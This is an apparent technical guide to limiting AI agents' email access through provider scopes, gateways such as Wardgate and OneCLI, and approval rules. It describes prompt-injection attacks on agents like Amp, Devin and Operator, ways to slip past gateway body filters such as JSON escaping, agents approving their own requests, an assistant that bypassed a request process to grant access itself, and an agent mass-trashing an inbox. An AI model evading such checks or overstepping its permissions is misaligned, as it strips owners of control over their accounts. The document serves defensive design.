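If each of the seven actions is either allowed or refused, there are 2⁷ = 128 combinations. The permissions in the first table can produce only a few of them.

Apart from gmail.settings.basic, the other five Gmail scopes give eight combinations: nothing; reading; sending; reading and sending; drafting and sending; reading, drafting and sending; everything in gmail.modify; and everything in full access. Each can come with or without gmail.settings.basic, which makes 16. Graph has three levels of access to messages (none, Mail.Read and Mail.ReadWrite), each with or without Mail.Send and with or without MailboxSettings.ReadWrite, which makes 3 × 2 × 2 = 12. None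 of these combinations allows only reading, archiving and trashing.

A provider would need 128 separate roles to cover every combination, and administrators would struggle to choose between them. If each of the seven actions could also require the user's approval, there would be 3⁷ = 2,187 combinations. Rules that depend on the sender or the folder would multiply the number again.

The arithmetic only partly explains why roles are coarse, since a provider could offer seven roles with one action each and let an administrator assign any selection of them. A more important reason is probably that every extra permission makes work for the users who have to understand it on a consent screen, the developers who have to justify it, and the administrators who have to keep track of it. Real mail interfaces also have many more than seven operations. Providers therefore bundle permissions for common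 types of app. For example, gmail.modify suits an ordinary mail program on a phone, which needs to read, file and send. An agent also needs to file mail but should be trusted less to send it, and the bundles weren't designed for that combination.

An action filter in a gateway avoids most of this work because one person writes one list for one agent. The filter can also enforce rules that none of Exchange's application roles can. By checking a request's contents, it can allow a Graph move to the archive folder and refuse a move to Deleted Items, although Microsoft uses the same operation and permission for both. It can also count requests and stop after fifty, or hold a request until the user approves it.

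### The case for using roles anyway

A major advantage of a provider's permissions over a gateway is that the agent can't bypass them, because the provider checks them at the account, whichever program makes the request. An attacker who steals a token that has only Mail.ReadWrite for one mailbox can read and change the mail in that mailbox but can't use the token to send from it. A gateway protects the account only as long as the agent has no other way in. The gateway also has to hold a credential that usually permits more than the gateway allows, so a bug in the gateway or theft of that credential exposes everything the credential can do.

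Roles are also easier to manage than gateways in a large organization. An administrator can see which applications have access to which mailboxes and remove an assignment without touching the machine where the agent runs. With gateways, a company may have a separate list on each employee's laptop, and the security team may not know about some of them. However, Exchange keeps its assignments separate from those in Entra ID, and Microsoft describes a combined view only as an upcoming feature.

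Removing a role is a poor way to stop an agent in an emergency, because Exchange caches permissions and a change takes between 30 minutes and two hours to take effect. The cache lasts longest for busy applications, so an agent in a runaway loop may keep its access for two hours after the administrator removes the role. The test command bypasses the cache, so it could show that the access is gone while the agent is still deleting mail. Yue needed her agent to stop within minutes, and a gateway that checks its rules on every request could have refused the agent's next request.

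It makes sense to use the narrowest permission the provider offers and add an action filter on top. On Graph, the filter has to block permanent deletion, but the provider still blocks sending if the agent gets around the filter. On Gmail, only the filter blocks sending, so a Gmail user has more reason to make sure the agent can never reach the token.

### A separate mailbox for the agent

Another option is to give the agent its own mailbox and no access to the main account. The user sets up a rule in the main account that forwards selected mail to the agent, such as newsletters and delivery notices. The agent can have full access to its own mailbox. If it deletes everything there, the user loses only copies, and any message it sends comes from its own address, not the user's.

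This needs only an ordinary forwarding rule, so it works with almost any provider. The rule runs before the model sees anything, so no email can persuade the agent to retrieve a password reset that was never forwarded to it. The rule has to list what to forward rather than what to exclude, because a user who forwards everything except mail from the bank will eventually forward something sensitive from a sender they hadn't thought of.

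The drawback of a separate mailbox is that the agent can't clear the user's inbox. It can summarize newsletters, draft replies and suggest which senders to unsubscribe from, but the original messages stay in the inbox until the user deals with them. The forwarding rule could also archive the originals, but then a fixed rule decides what leaves the inbox and the agent's judgement adds little. A separate mailbox therefore works well for an assistant that reads and drafts, but poorly for one that has to manage the user's inbox.

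Exchange and IMAP can restrict an agent to some of the mail while letting it work on the original messages. An Exchange administrator can limit the agent's role to one shared team mailbox, so that it has no access to anybody's personal mail. On an IMAP server with access rights, the owner can give the agent's account access to only the archive and a folder called "For the agent". The owner then moves the messages that the agent may handle into that folder, and the agent files them.

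### Rich Authorization Requests

A newer OAuth standard would let a provider grant exactly the actions an agent needs. OAuth is the system behind most consent screens and access tokens, and its scopes are plain strings such as gmail.modify. *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (RFC 9396), by Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell (2023), defines a way for an app to send a structured description of the access it wants. In one example, an app asks to transfer a specific amount of money to a specific merchant. A scope called "payments" could hardly express those details, and no bank could offer a separate scope for every amount.

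An inbox-clearing agent might send a request like this one, in which the type "mailbox" is invented for illustration:

```json
{
  "type": "mailbox",
  "identifier": "inbox",
  "actions": ["read", "archive", "trash"]
}
```

The provider would show the user the three actions, attach them to the token if the user agreed, and check them on every request. These permissions would be as precise as an action filter's, and the provider would enforce them itself, so there would be no proxy to bypass. This would also cover all 128 combinations without anyone having to name them. An app could request a new grant for each task, which would bring the provider closer to Progent, a research system with permissions written for each task.

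The standard defines common fields such as "actions" but leaves each provider to decide which types it supports and what the actions in them mean. A provider must refuse a type it doesn't recognize, so a developer can't get finer permissions just by asking for them. Providers would also have to agree on definitions before the same request could work with all of them. For example, "archive" removes a label in Gmail but moves the message to another folder in Graph, and "delete" could mean moving a message to the trash or erasing it.

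Neither Google nor Microsoft appears to accept these requests for mail. Their reference pages for archiving, trashing and sending still list only scopes and named permissions. The main obstacle is probably that the mail services would have to check permission for each operation separately, whereas they now check for one permission that covers several. Consent screens would also need to change, because a user shown seven separate permissions may well accept them all without reading them.

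## Wardgate: a proxy that holds the mail password

Google and Microsoft don't offer a permission limited to reading, archiving and trashing, so an owner who wants one has to put a program between the agent and the account. Wardgate (2026) is an open-source program that does this. Its developers had OpenClaw's users in mind and created the public repository on 3 February 2026, about three weeks before Yue described what had happened to her inbox. OpenClaw has its own access controls, but Wardgate's developers argue that relying on them means trusting the agent, the application and every later change to its code. Wardgate keeps the rules and the mail password in a separate program, so the agent never needs the password.

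### One request in six steps

Suppose the owner has connected a mailbox under the name "imap-personal", and the agent wants to archive message 4821. The agent has no connection to the mail server. It sends a web request to Wardgate instead:

```
POST /imap-personal/folders/INBOX/messages/4821/move?to=Archive
Authorization: Bearer (the agent's own key)
```

POST is the method, which web programs generally use for requests that change something, while GET fetches information. The path comes next and ends at "move". Everything after the question mark is the query string, which here names the destination folder. Wardgate handles the request in six steps:

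1. It checks the agent's key, which works only at the gateway and is useless at the mail server.
2. It compares the request with the owner's rules for that mailbox.
3. If the rules allow the request, it attaches the real username and password.
4. It forwards the request to the mail server.
5. It logs the request and the response.
6. It returns the response to the agent.

The response in the last step can include the full text of an email, along with any prompt injection in it. The gateway limits what the agent can do after reading a malicious message, but doesn't stop the agent from reading it.

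*Caging the Agents* (2026), a security design for AI agents in healthcare, uses a similar arrangement, with a proxy in its own container beside each agent. It points out that an attacker who takes over the agent gets access to the proxy but not to the keys behind it. The attacker can still make any request the rules allow, but the gateway's owner can cancel the agent's key without changing the mail password. A stolen mail password would work from anywhere until the owner changed it.

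The agent's key still needs protection, because anyone who copies it can use it. *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) describes a gateway that ties an agent's access to one session, so that an attacker can't replay a copied request later. The paper reports a prototype and a plan for evaluating it, but no results. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes keeping the agent's key in hardware, where nobody can copy it. Wardgate's README describes neither protection. For a personal mailbox, making the gateway reachable only from the agent's machine is probably enough.

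Wardgate's log could help an owner reconstruct an accident, but by default the dashboard keeps only the latest 1,000 entries in memory and loses them when the program restarts. An agent that clears several thousand messages would push out the record of its first actions, so the owner should save the program's output to a file. *aiAuthZ* (2026), another gateway design, records each decision before the action takes effect, so a crash is less likely to leave an action unrecorded.

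### Allow, deny and ask

Each Wardgate rule has one of three results. "Allow" forwards the request immediately, "deny" returns an error, and "ask" holds the request for a person to approve or refuse. Wardgate notifies the person of a held request through Slack or another service, with a link to its dashboard. The agent waits for an answer until a time limit runs out, which is five minutes in the README's example.

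The person answers the gateway directly, but that helps only if the agent can't answer for them. Wardgate protects the dashboard with an administrator's key, and its command-line tool reads the same key from an environment variable (a setting that programs can read). If the owner sets that variable where the agent runs, the agent can approve its own requests. Vivek Vuppala, a product leader who has worked on agent security, warns in Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority* that an approval means nothing if the agent can click the button. For riskier actions, he recommends a confirmation that the agent can't produce, such as a passkey tap or a biometric check.

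Wardgate reads the rules from top to bottom and applies the first one that matches. This list suits an owner who keeps bank mail in a separate folder:

```yaml
rules:
  - match: { method: GET, path: "/folders/Banking*" }
    action: deny
  - match: { method: GET }
    action: allow
  - match: { method: POST, path: "/folders/INBOX/messages/*/move" }
    action: ask
  - match: { method: "*" }
    action: deny
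```

The agent can read every folder except "Banking" and needs approval to move a message out of the inbox. The last rule blocks everything else.

If the owner swaps the first two rules, the general permission to read comes first and matches every GET request. Wardgate never reaches the rule about the bank folder, so the agent can read that folder. Nothing appears broken, so the owner may never find out. If the owner swaps the last two rules, the general refusal blocks every move and the agent can't archive anything, which the owner will notice almost immediately. Narrow rules should come before broad ones, and the owner should test the list with a few requests that ought to fail.

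The Wardgate README appears to have a mistake in its mail rules. Its example allows only paths that begin with "/inbox", but the mail paths it lists all begin with "/folders", so read literally, the example refuses every request. This is a safe error, although a frustrated user might fix it by allowing everything. Wardgate also has an IMAP preset that replaces the paths with five settings: listing folders, reading the inbox, reading all folders, marking messages as read, and moving messages. The owner sets each one to allow, deny or ask.

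### What the IMAP adapter leaves out

For services that already have a web interface, such as the task manager Todoist, Wardgate can pass on any request that the rules allow, so whoever writes the rules has to know which requests are dangerous. IMAP works differently from a web interface, so the developers wrote an adapter that accepts web requests and carries them out over IMAP.

The adapter described in the Wardgate README accepts only five requests, which match the preset's settings fairly closely: list the folders, fetch the messages in a folder, fetch one message in full, mark a message as read, and move a message. IMAP can do much more, including erasing messages, but the adapter has no code for those requests, so even a rule that allows everything wouldn't let the agent permanently delete a message.

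| Action | What the agent can do through Wardgate |
|---|---|
| Read | Yes, and rules can limit it to certain folders |
| Archive | Yes, as a move |
| Trash | Yes, as a move |
| Permanently delete | No request for it |
| Draft | No request for it |
| Send | Only if the owner also connects the SMTP adapter |
| Change filters or settings | No request for it |

IMAP requires the same access rights for archiving a message as for permanently deleting it, and the adapter also reduces the risk this creates. Through Wardgate, the agent names a message and a destination, and the adapter carries out the move, so the agent can't request deletion without a move. The password still permits deletion, and the protection depends on the adapter's code being correct.

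Archiving and trashing are harder to separate. Both are moves, and their requests differ only in the destination folder, which is given in the query string (for example, "?to=Archive"). The rules in the February 2026 README match a request's method and path, with optional limits on rate and time of day, but none checks the destination. The preset also has a single setting for all moves. An owner could therefore allow both, refuse both, or require approval for both, but apparently couldn't allow one and refuse the other. Adding "?to=Archive" to the path in a rule probably wouldn't work either, because Wardgate is written in Go, and Go programs usually handle the query string separately from the path. The developers may have changed this since. An owner can check by writing a rule against trashing and having the agent try to trash a worthless message.

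If the mail server supports access rights for each folder, the owner can make up for this by giving Wardgate a separate login that can insert messages into the archive but not into the trash. The server then refuses any move to the trash. This also works better than giving the login directly to the agent, because a move requires the right to erase messages from the inbox, and the agent can't ask the adapter to use that right for anything else. A more general solution would be to change the adapter to accept separate "archive" and "trash" requests, each with a destination fixed by the owner, so that the existing rules could treat them differently.

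Requiring approval for every move would have protected Yue's inbox, but each request moves only one message, so the owner couldn't approve moves in batches. The README says the reviewer will see the full contents of outgoing mail, but doesn't say the same for moves. The reviewer may see only a message number and two folder names, which isn't enough to tell whether the message matters.

The rules also don't take a message's sender into account. The developers warn against letting an agent see two-factor authentication codes, but those codes arrive in the inbox, so an agent allowed to read the inbox can see them. The owner can set up an ordinary mail filter that moves such messages to another folder as they arrive, and have Wardgate block access to that folder.

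### Recipients and approval for sending

Wardgate sends mail through a separate SMTP adapter, which the owner has to connect even if it uses the same password. If an agent only clears an inbox, the owner can leave the adapter unconnected so that the agent can't send mail through Wardgate.

The adapter is more useful for an assistant that answers mail. The owner lists known recipients, who can receive messages without approval, and turns on a setting that holds messages to anyone else. The reviewer sees the recipient, subject and body before deciding. If a malicious email persuades the agent to forward password resets to a stranger, Wardgate holds the message because the stranger's address isn't on the list, and the owner has a good chance of catching it.

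The list works only if its entries are narrow. The README's example is a whole domain, "@company.com", which is reasonable for an employee who mostly writes to colleagues. An owner who added "@gmail.com" because several friends use Gmail would also let the agent write to any attacker with a Gmail address. A request can also include CC and BCC recipients and a reply-to address. The README doesn't specify whether the check covers these fields, so the owner should test it, since a single BCC is enough to leak a message.

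The adapter can also block messages that contain certain words, such as "password" or "secret". This might stop an agent from forwarding a reset email in full, but the agent could send just the link. The filter would also block a harmless reply that mentions a password. The recipient list is a much stronger check, because an attacker can reword a message more easily than receive mail at somebody else's address.

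### Closing the other routes

Wardgate's developers promise that agents never see the owner's credentials, but Wardgate can only protect the copy it holds. The agent's computer may also have a browser logged in to webmail, a mail program with a saved password, or a token from an earlier setup. If the agent uses any of these, its requests bypass Wardgate and don't appear in the log. For example, Yue's agent reached Gmail through gog. If she had installed Wardgate but left gog's token in place, only an instruction in the model's context would have kept the agent from using gog.

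An agent may try another route even when no attacker is involved. Vuppala's team tested an assistant that was supposed to file requests for access to company data. When a tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was the next day, the assistant skipped the request and tried to grant the access itself. People reported other cases in 2026 of agents finding routes their operators hadn't intended.

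To prevent this, the gateway first has to run somewhere the agent can't read its files. Wardgate's quick-start instructions put the passwords in a plain text file called `.env` and start the program on the local machine. If the agent runs under the same user account and can use the shell, it can open the file and read the passwords the gateway is meant to hide. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, a 2026 survey, found that many agent frameworks also guide developers to keep keys in unencrypted environment variables.

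The agent also mustn't be able to change the rules. Christodorescu and colleagues describe an attack on Amp, a coding agent that could edit its own settings file. Malicious text got the agent to add commands to the list it could run automatically. *aiAuthZ* avoids both problems by running the gateway on a different machine from the agent, where the agent has no credentials to read or rewrite the rules and secrets. A personal user could run the gateway on a second small computer, or at least under a separate user account that the agent can't access.

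To maintain this separation, the agent should be in a virtual machine and the gateway outside it. According to OpenClaw's documentation, a virtual machine around the whole application protects the rest of the computer but leaves the agent, its credentials and its shell together inside.

The owner should also limit the agent's network connections to the gateway and the few other services it needs. A password the owner forgot to remove is much less useful to an agent that can't reach the mail server, and the limit also makes it harder for an attacker to get secrets out. Christodorescu and colleagues describe another case in which hidden instructions got the coding agent Devin to send secrets from its environment variables to an attacker's server. They recommend blocking connections to arbitrary servers. Limiting connections is easy for an agent that only tidies mail, but harder for one that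 also does research on the web, because it needs many more of them.

Finally, the owner should cancel old tokens, log out of webmail on the agent's machine, and change the mail password, giving the new one only to Wardgate. To check the setup, the owner can log in to the agent's account on that machine and try to open the mailbox without the gateway.

### Agents that operate a screen

An agent that works by looking at a screen and clicking is much harder to put behind Wardgate. It would normally use webmail in a browser, but Wardgate offers an API rather than a web page. If the browser is logged in to the mail account, the agent can do whatever the user can, including sending mail and changing settings.

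An attack can exploit a login that isn't part of the agent's task. Christodorescu and colleagues describe an attack on OpenAI's Operator, a browser agent, while it was looking into an entry in a software project's issue tracker. Malicious text led it to open the settings page of another website where the user was logged in and copy personal information from there to the attacker's page. They advise against asking the user to confirm every page visit, because the user may lack the expertise or patience to judge each one.

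Filtering the browser's traffic is a more promising approach. *ceLLMate* (2025) intercepts the HTTP requests that a browser sends to websites. A click that archives a message produces such a request, so the filter can assess the click by what it does rather than where on the screen it lands. The filter needs a description of what each request means, which *ceLLMate* gets partly from the website's developers. Without their help, somebody would have to work out a webmail site's requests by hand and keep up with every change. *ceLLMate* also covers only a browser session reserved for the agent. An agent that controls the whole desktop could bypass the filter by opening a mail program.

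For now, a screen-operating agent is safer if it runs in its own virtual machine with no mail login and reaches the mailbox through a gateway's API. This is somewhat less convenient, since people often choose such agents because they can use a site the way a person does.

### One program with every password

A gateway puts many credentials in one place. Besides mail, Wardgate has presets for GitHub, Google Calendar and Cloudflare. A Cloudflare credential can control the settings that direct a company's web traffic and email. Someone who breaks into a fully configured gateway could get all of these credentials at once. An owner can reduce the damage by running a separate copy of Wardgate that holds only the mail credentials.

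Leaving passwords with the agent, the usual alternative, isn't very safe either. *Caging the Agents* reports that an audit of a group of agents found credentials scattered across shell startup files, configuration files that any user on the machine could read, and `.env` files in the agents' workspaces. Guarding one program and replacing the passwords in it is easier than finding every scattered copy. A gateway can also encrypt what it stores, as *aiAuthZ* does with its keys, messages and tool results. This helps if someone steals the disk, but the *aiAuthZ* gateway holds the master key, so an attacker who controls the running program could probably decrypt everything. A gateway on a separate machine is probably safer than leaving the password with the agent, while one that shares the agent's user account protects against little more than honest mistakes.

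That judgement assumes that the gateway's own code is sound, and there is little outside evidence about Wardgate's. No independent security audit appears to be public. The project had five stars (user bookmarks) on GitHub four days after its developers created the repository, and by March 2026 its page showed 111 stars and eight forks (copies people make to modify the code). Stars don't show that anyone has checked the code for flaws. The page also listed no public members, so a user can't easily tell how many people would be available to fix a serious bug.

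The March page also describes an added feature, "conclaves", which lets agents run commands on remote machines under the gateway's rules. This may be useful to developers, but an agent that clears an inbox doesn't need it, and it adds code that could go wrong to a program that holds passwords. The source code is public under the AGPL licence, so a cautious owner can read the mail adapters before giving the gateway a real password. They can also leave the other features unconfigured and try the gateway on a disposable account first.

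## OneCLI: writing a read, archive and delete rule for Gmail

Wardgate lets an agent make only five kinds of mail request, because its developers wrote code for only five. OneCLI, another open-source gateway, checks the requests that a program would normally send to Gmail and passes them on, so an agent can make many more kinds of request. Google's page of usage limits lists 59 Gmail methods (operations that a program can request). An owner who wants the agent only to read, archive and trash mail has to write rules that allow a few of these methods and block the rest.

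OneCLI holds the account's credentials and attaches them to a request only after the rules allow it, so the agent never has the Gmail token. On 24 March 2026, NanoClaw, an open-source framework for running agents, announced that it was adopting OneCLI as its default route to outside services. NanoClaw already ran each agent in its own container, an isolated environment with separate files and processes, but its previous proxy held every secret in memory. In *NanoClaw Adopts OneCLI Agent Vault*, Cohen (2026) used Yue's inbox to argue for the change, and claimed that with a limit of three deletions an hour, Yue would have lost only three emails.

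### Organization rules and agent grants

OneCLI checks each request against organization rules and grants, and both have to permit it. Organization rules apply to everyone in an organization, or to chosen users and groups. Each grant lets one agent use one credential, such as a Gmail account, and an agent without a grant can't use the account. A grant can't loosen an organization rule, so if the organization blocks sending, an agent whose grant includes sending still can't send.

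Organization rules form an ordered list. As in Wardgate, the first match decides, and a default rule covers any request that nothing matched. OneCLI's *Policy Rules* describes two main ways to identify a request:

- By named tool, such as `send_email` in Gmail. OneCLI works out which requests belong to the tool.
- By web address, meaning the host (`gmail.googleapis.com`), the path and the method. The owner has to know Gmail's interface but can be more exact.

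A rule can also have conditions on the request body, which contains details such as the labels to change. A condition can only test whether the body, or one named field in it, contains a given piece of text. If a rule has several conditions, all of them must hold.

An allow rule can also cap the number of calls or require approval. For approval, the gateway keeps the agent's connection open for up to five minutes and refuses the request if nobody answers. The reviewer sees the request's method, URL, most of its headers and a preview of its body. As with moves in Wardgate, the reviewer can hardly tell which email a Gmail trash request affects, because the request's body is empty and the URL identifies the message only by an ID. OneCLI lets developers handle approvals with their own program, which could look up the message first and show its sender and subject.

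NanoClaw later added approval cards in Slack, WhatsApp and Teams. According to SiliconANGLE's *NanoClaw partners with Vercel to deliver one-click approvals for AI agents* (2026), each card includes a description of the agent's proposed action and the reason for it. If the agent writes that description, it is less trustworthy than a subject line fetched from Gmail, because an email that has misled the agent can also influence what the agent writes.

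OneCLI's *Agent Access* describes grants, in which the owner sets each tool to allow, ask or never. OneCLI blocks any tool the owner doesn't name, including tools it adds to the catalogue later, but a "full access" grant includes new tools automatically. Each Gmail account has its own grants, which would have suited Yue, who needed different rules for different accounts.

Changes to grants take effect immediately, so removing a grant is the quickest way to stop a runaway agent. A change to an organization rule in the web console, such as a new block, stays a draft and has no effect until somebody publishes it.

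### What the free version lacks

The free, self-hosted Community edition has grants, but no organization level, no rules by web address, no conditions on the body and no rate limits. The "ask" setting requires a plan with manual approvals.

Cohen's announcement included a command for setting a rate limit, but OneCLI has since retired the interface for such rules and now offers rate limits only at the organization level. Someone who runs NanoClaw with the current Community edition apparently can't set the limit that Cohen said would have saved Yue's inbox.

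OneCLI's hosted service has a free plan too, but it allows only 500 integration calls a month, according to its *Simple, transparent pricing*. An agent that reads each message before moving it makes two calls per message, so it could handle at most 250 messages a month.

### The seven actions as Gmail requests

The paths in this table all begin with `/gmail/v1/users/me`, where `me` stands for the logged-in user.

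| Action | Gmail method | Request |
|---|---|---|
| Read | messages.list, messages.get | `GET /messages`, `GET /messages/{id}` |
| Archive | messages.modify | `POST /messages/{id}/modify`, with `INBOX` in the field `removeLabelIds` |
| Trash | messages.trash | `POST /messages/{id}/trash` |
| Permanently delete | messages.delete, messages.batchDelete | `DELETE /messages/{id}`, `POST /messages/batchDelete` |
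| Draft | drafts.create | `POST /drafts` |
| Send | messages.send, drafts.send | `POST /messages/send`, `POST /drafts/send` |
| Change filters or settings | settings.filters.create and others | `POST /settings/filters` and others |

Gmail has no separate method for archiving. A program archives a message by calling `messages.modify` to remove the `INBOX` label. The same method can add the `TRASH` or `SPAM` label, so a program can archive a message, trash it or mark it as spam through the same address.

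OneCLI's named tools have the same problem. OneCLI's *Gmail Integration* lists one action, "Modify message", for changing labels, marking mail as read and archiving, and a separate action for trashing. If an owner allows "Modify message" and sets "Trash message" to ask, the agent may still be able to trash mail without approval by adding the `TRASH` label. OneCLI doesn't document whether it checks for this, and the Community edition has no body conditions that could block it. A Community user can therefore let an agent read and trash mail, but letting it archive probably also lets it change other labels.

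The HTTP method is also a poor guide to what a Gmail request does. OneCLI suggests blocking all `DELETE` requests to an email service as an example of a useful rule. On Gmail, this would stop an agent from erasing messages one at a time, but not from trashing them or erasing them in bulk, because both of those are `POST` requests.

### A policy for reading, archiving and trashing

The following five organization rules allow the three actions and refuse everything else. They are in shorthand, and the star stands for any text.

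```
1  allow  GET   /gmail/v1/users/me/*
2  block  POST  /gmail/v1/users/me/messages/*/modify
                if the body contains "addLabelIds"
3  allow  POST  /gmail/v1/users/me/messages/*/modify
                if removeLabelIds contains "INBOX"
4  allow  POST  /gmail/v1/users/me/messages/*/trash
5  block  everything else at gmail.googleapis.com
```

Rule 1 covers reading. Rule 2 refuses any request that adds a label, which archiving never requires. Rule 3 then allows the agent to remove the `INBOX` label. In OneCLI's own syntax, rule 3 looks like this:

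```bash
onecli org policy rules create \
  --name "Archive" \
  --action allow \
  --targets '[{"kind":"network",
    "hostPattern":"gmail.googleapis.com",
    "pathPattern":"/gmail/v1/users/me/messages/*/modify",
    "method":"POST"}]' \
  --conditions '[{"target":"body","operator":"contains",
    "value":"INBOX","key":"removeLabelIds"}]'
```

OneCLI doesn't document how a condition treats a list field such as `removeLabelIds`. If rule 3 never matches, the agent can't archive anything and the owner will soon notice. The owner can then use two conditions that search the whole request body, one for `removeLabelIds` and one for `INBOX`.

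Rule 5 acts as a default for Gmail alone. The organization's default rule covers every service. NanoClaw sends its agents' outgoing web traffic through the gateway, so setting that default to block would also cut an agent off from its language model unless another rule allowed the connection.

The agent also needs a grant that allows searching, reading, modifying and trashing. The grant limits only that agent, while the organization rules apply to every agent of the users they cover. If a user has one agent that clears the inbox and another that answers mail, these five rules would stop the answering agent from sending. That user would have to rely on separate grants, which are less precise than the rules.

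Rule 5 also covers URL paths that the owner may not have thought of. Gmail accepts the user's email address in place of `me`, so a rule that blocked only `/users/me/messages/send` would miss the same request with the email address in the path. Gmail also accepts outgoing mail at a second path that begins with `/upload`. No earlier rule matches either request, so rule 5 applies and the gateway refuses both.

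### Nine requests under the policy

The ID `18c2` stands for one message.

| Request | What it would do | Result | Is the address enough to judge it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `GET /messages/18c2` | Read the message | Rule 1 allows it | Yes |
| `POST /messages/18c2/modify`, removing `INBOX` | Archive it | Rule 3 allows it | No |
| `POST /messages/18c2/modify`, adding `TRASH` | Trash it | Rule 2 blocks it | No |
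| `POST /messages/18c2/modify`, removing `INBOX` and adding `SPAM` | Mark it as spam | Rule 2 blocks it | No |
| `POST /messages/18c2/trash` | Trash it | Rule 4 allows it | Yes |
| `POST /messages/batchModify`, removing `INBOX` | Archive up to 1,000 messages | Rule 5 blocks it | No |
| `POST /batch/gmail/v1` | Run up to 100 separate calls | Rule 5 blocks it | No |
| `POST /drafts` | Write a draft | Rule 5 blocks it | Yes |
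| `POST /settings/filters` | Create a mail filter | Rule 5 blocks it | Yes |

The agent is allowed to trash mail, but blocking the `TRASH` label leaves it only one way to do so, which rule 4 covers. If the owner later adds an approval requirement or a rate limit to rule 4, it will apply to all trashing.

Rule 2 has to come before rule 3 because the spam request removes `INBOX`, so rule 3 on its own would allow it. Gmail deletes spam after 30 days, just as it does trash, and the owner never gave the agent permission to mark anything as spam.

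The bulk label change is a single Gmail method that makes the same change to many messages. A batch request, despite the similar name, packs up to 100 separate calls into one web request. Each call has its own method and path inside the body, so one batch could contain a search, an archive and a sent message. A gateway that checks only the outer address can't tell which calls a batch contains. It would have to unpack the body and run each call through the rules. Refusing batches is much simpler and only slows the agent somewhat.

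A filter affects mail that hasn't arrived yet. Google's *Manage Gmail filters* explains that a filter can archive, trash or forward incoming messages, but can forward them only to an address that Google has verified, which makes it harder to send mail to a stranger. But an agent would need only one request, and no verification, to create a filter that trashes every message from the user's bank.

### What a "contains" condition misses

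The two body conditions handle ordinary label changes well, but they can't require that a request do only one thing. If the agent asks to remove both `INBOX` and the user's "Taxes" label from a message, rule 3 allows both removals because the list of labels to remove contains `INBOX`.

Rule 2 lists what is forbidden, so it can go out of date. An older Google reference gives three fields for the body of a bulk label change. The current one gives five, including `addClassificationLabels`, which is for a separate kind of label. That name doesn't contain `addLabelIds`, so if an owner had allowed bulk changes and copied rule 2 to cover them, the copied rule would not have matched the new field.

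An attacker may also be able to disguise the text. The request bodies are in JSON, which allows the letter "a" to be written as `\u0061`, so a request could add a label without the exact text `addLabelIds` appearing in the body. An agent is very unlikely to do this by accident, but an attacker could send an email telling it to. The disguise would work if OneCLI searches the body without first decoding the JSON. OneCLI doesn't document whether it decodes first, so a cautious owner would test this.

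The test works poorly for some of OneCLI's own suggestions. One example requires approval for large payments by checking whether the amount contains "10000", which catches 10000 and 110000 but lets 20000 through without approval. OneCLI also suggests requiring approval for outgoing emails whose contents match a condition. Programs usually send Gmail the whole email in an encoded form called base64, which hides words such as "password". Unless the gateway decodes the email first, a condition that looks for that word won't match, and a reviewer won't be able to read the email in the body preview.

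A reliable archive rule would check the structure of the request. It would require `removeLabelIds` to contain exactly one item, `INBOX`, and refuse any request with other fields, including fields that Google might add later. OneCLI's conditions can't express this. The developers could instead add a separate "archive" tool that accepts only a message ID and builds the Gmail request itself, much as Wardgate's adapter does for moves. Until then, the five rules protect well against an agent's mistakes but less well against an attacker who knows how the conditions work.

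### Three Gmail calls an hour

Cohen's announcement includes a command that caps Gmail calls at three an hour. The command matches calls only by their host, `gmail.googleapis.com`, so searches and reads count toward the cap, although Cohen describes it as a limit of three deletions an hour. An agent that reads each message before trashing it makes two calls per message, so it would get through three messages every two hours. Clearing 3,000 messages would take 2,000 hours, or about 12 weeks, even without counting the searches, so few owners would keep the limit for long.

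The same limit is also far too loose, because one call can affect many messages.

| Type of call | Messages that one call can trash | Messages that three calls can trash |
|---|---|---|
| messages.trash | 1 | 3 |
| threads.trash | All those in one conversation | All those in three conversations |
| messages.batchModify, adding `TRASH` | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| A batch of 100 batchModify calls | 100,000 | 300,000 |

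The last row assumes that the gateway counts a batch as one request. The agent needs message IDs to make a bulk change, and a Gmail search, which also counts towards the limit, returns at most 500 of them. An agent with no saved IDs could spend two calls on searches and the third on trashing 1,000 messages. If it already had enough IDs, it could use all three calls for bulk changes and trash 3,000 messages in an hour. Yue's agent reported trashing and archiving hundreds of emails, which would take one or two bulk calls.

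Fishner, in *NanoClaw Now Uses Agent Vault as Its Default Credential Layer*, gives the same command on OneCLI's own blog and makes the same claim about three emails. He also concedes that a gateway like OneCLI only limits the damage from bad decisions and doesn't prevent them. That is a fair description of rate limits in general, but this one limits the damage to three emails only if the agent trashes them one at a time.

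Google's rate limits do little to slow an agent that is trashing mail. Each user of an app gets 6,000 units a minute. Trashing one message uses 20 units and a bulk label change uses 50, so an agent could trash 300 messages a minute individually, or 120,000 with bulk changes. Combining requests into a batch doesn't get around the limit. *Send batch requests*, Google's guide to the same batch format in another of its interfaces, explains that a batch of *n* requests counts toward the limit as *n* separate requests.

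A rate limit meant to protect an inbox should count the messages the agent archives or trashes, whichever method it uses. A bulk call that names 400 messages should count as 400. Trashing a conversation should count every message in it, so the gateway has to look up how many there are. Reads need a separate, much higher limit because an agent has to read a lot of mail to sort it well.

OneCLI can't count the message IDs in a request body, but the five-rule policy makes this unnecessary. The policy blocks bulk changes, batches and changes to whole conversations, so each call that archives or trashes mail affects only one message. The owner can set separate caps for archiving (rule 3) and trashing (rule 4). OneCLI counts each agent's calls separately, so with a cap of 50 an hour, two agents that share a mailbox could trash 100 messages an hour. A single count for the whole mailbox would be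 safer.

The right cap depends on how quickly the owner would notice a problem. At 50 messages an hour, an agent would need 60 hours to trash 3,000. An owner could reasonably set a much higher cap for archiving, because archived messages stay in the account. They could raise the cap on trashing only while watching the agent work.

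## Claude's Gmail connector: per-tool settings and approval prompts

An owner has to know Gmail's interface well to write good rules in OneCLI. Anthropic's Gmail connector, which links its AI assistant Claude to a user's account, has a much simpler filter. The connector has a fixed list of tools, and for each one the user chooses whether Claude can use it freely, has to ask first, or can't use it at all. Anthropic runs the filter, so the user has nothing to install but has to trust one company with the model, the filter and the connection to Google.

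### From searching to sending in under a year

In late 2025 the connector could only search mail, and Anthropic's *Using the Gmail and Google Calendar Integrations* stated that it didn't support creating or modifying emails. A malicious email could mislead Claude about what was in the inbox, but couldn't make it forward anything through the connector. By August 2026 Claude could send, reply to and forward mail, as Schoon reported in *Claude can now send emails in Gmail, even without your approval*. By default, each of these actions required the user's approval, but there was an option to send without it.

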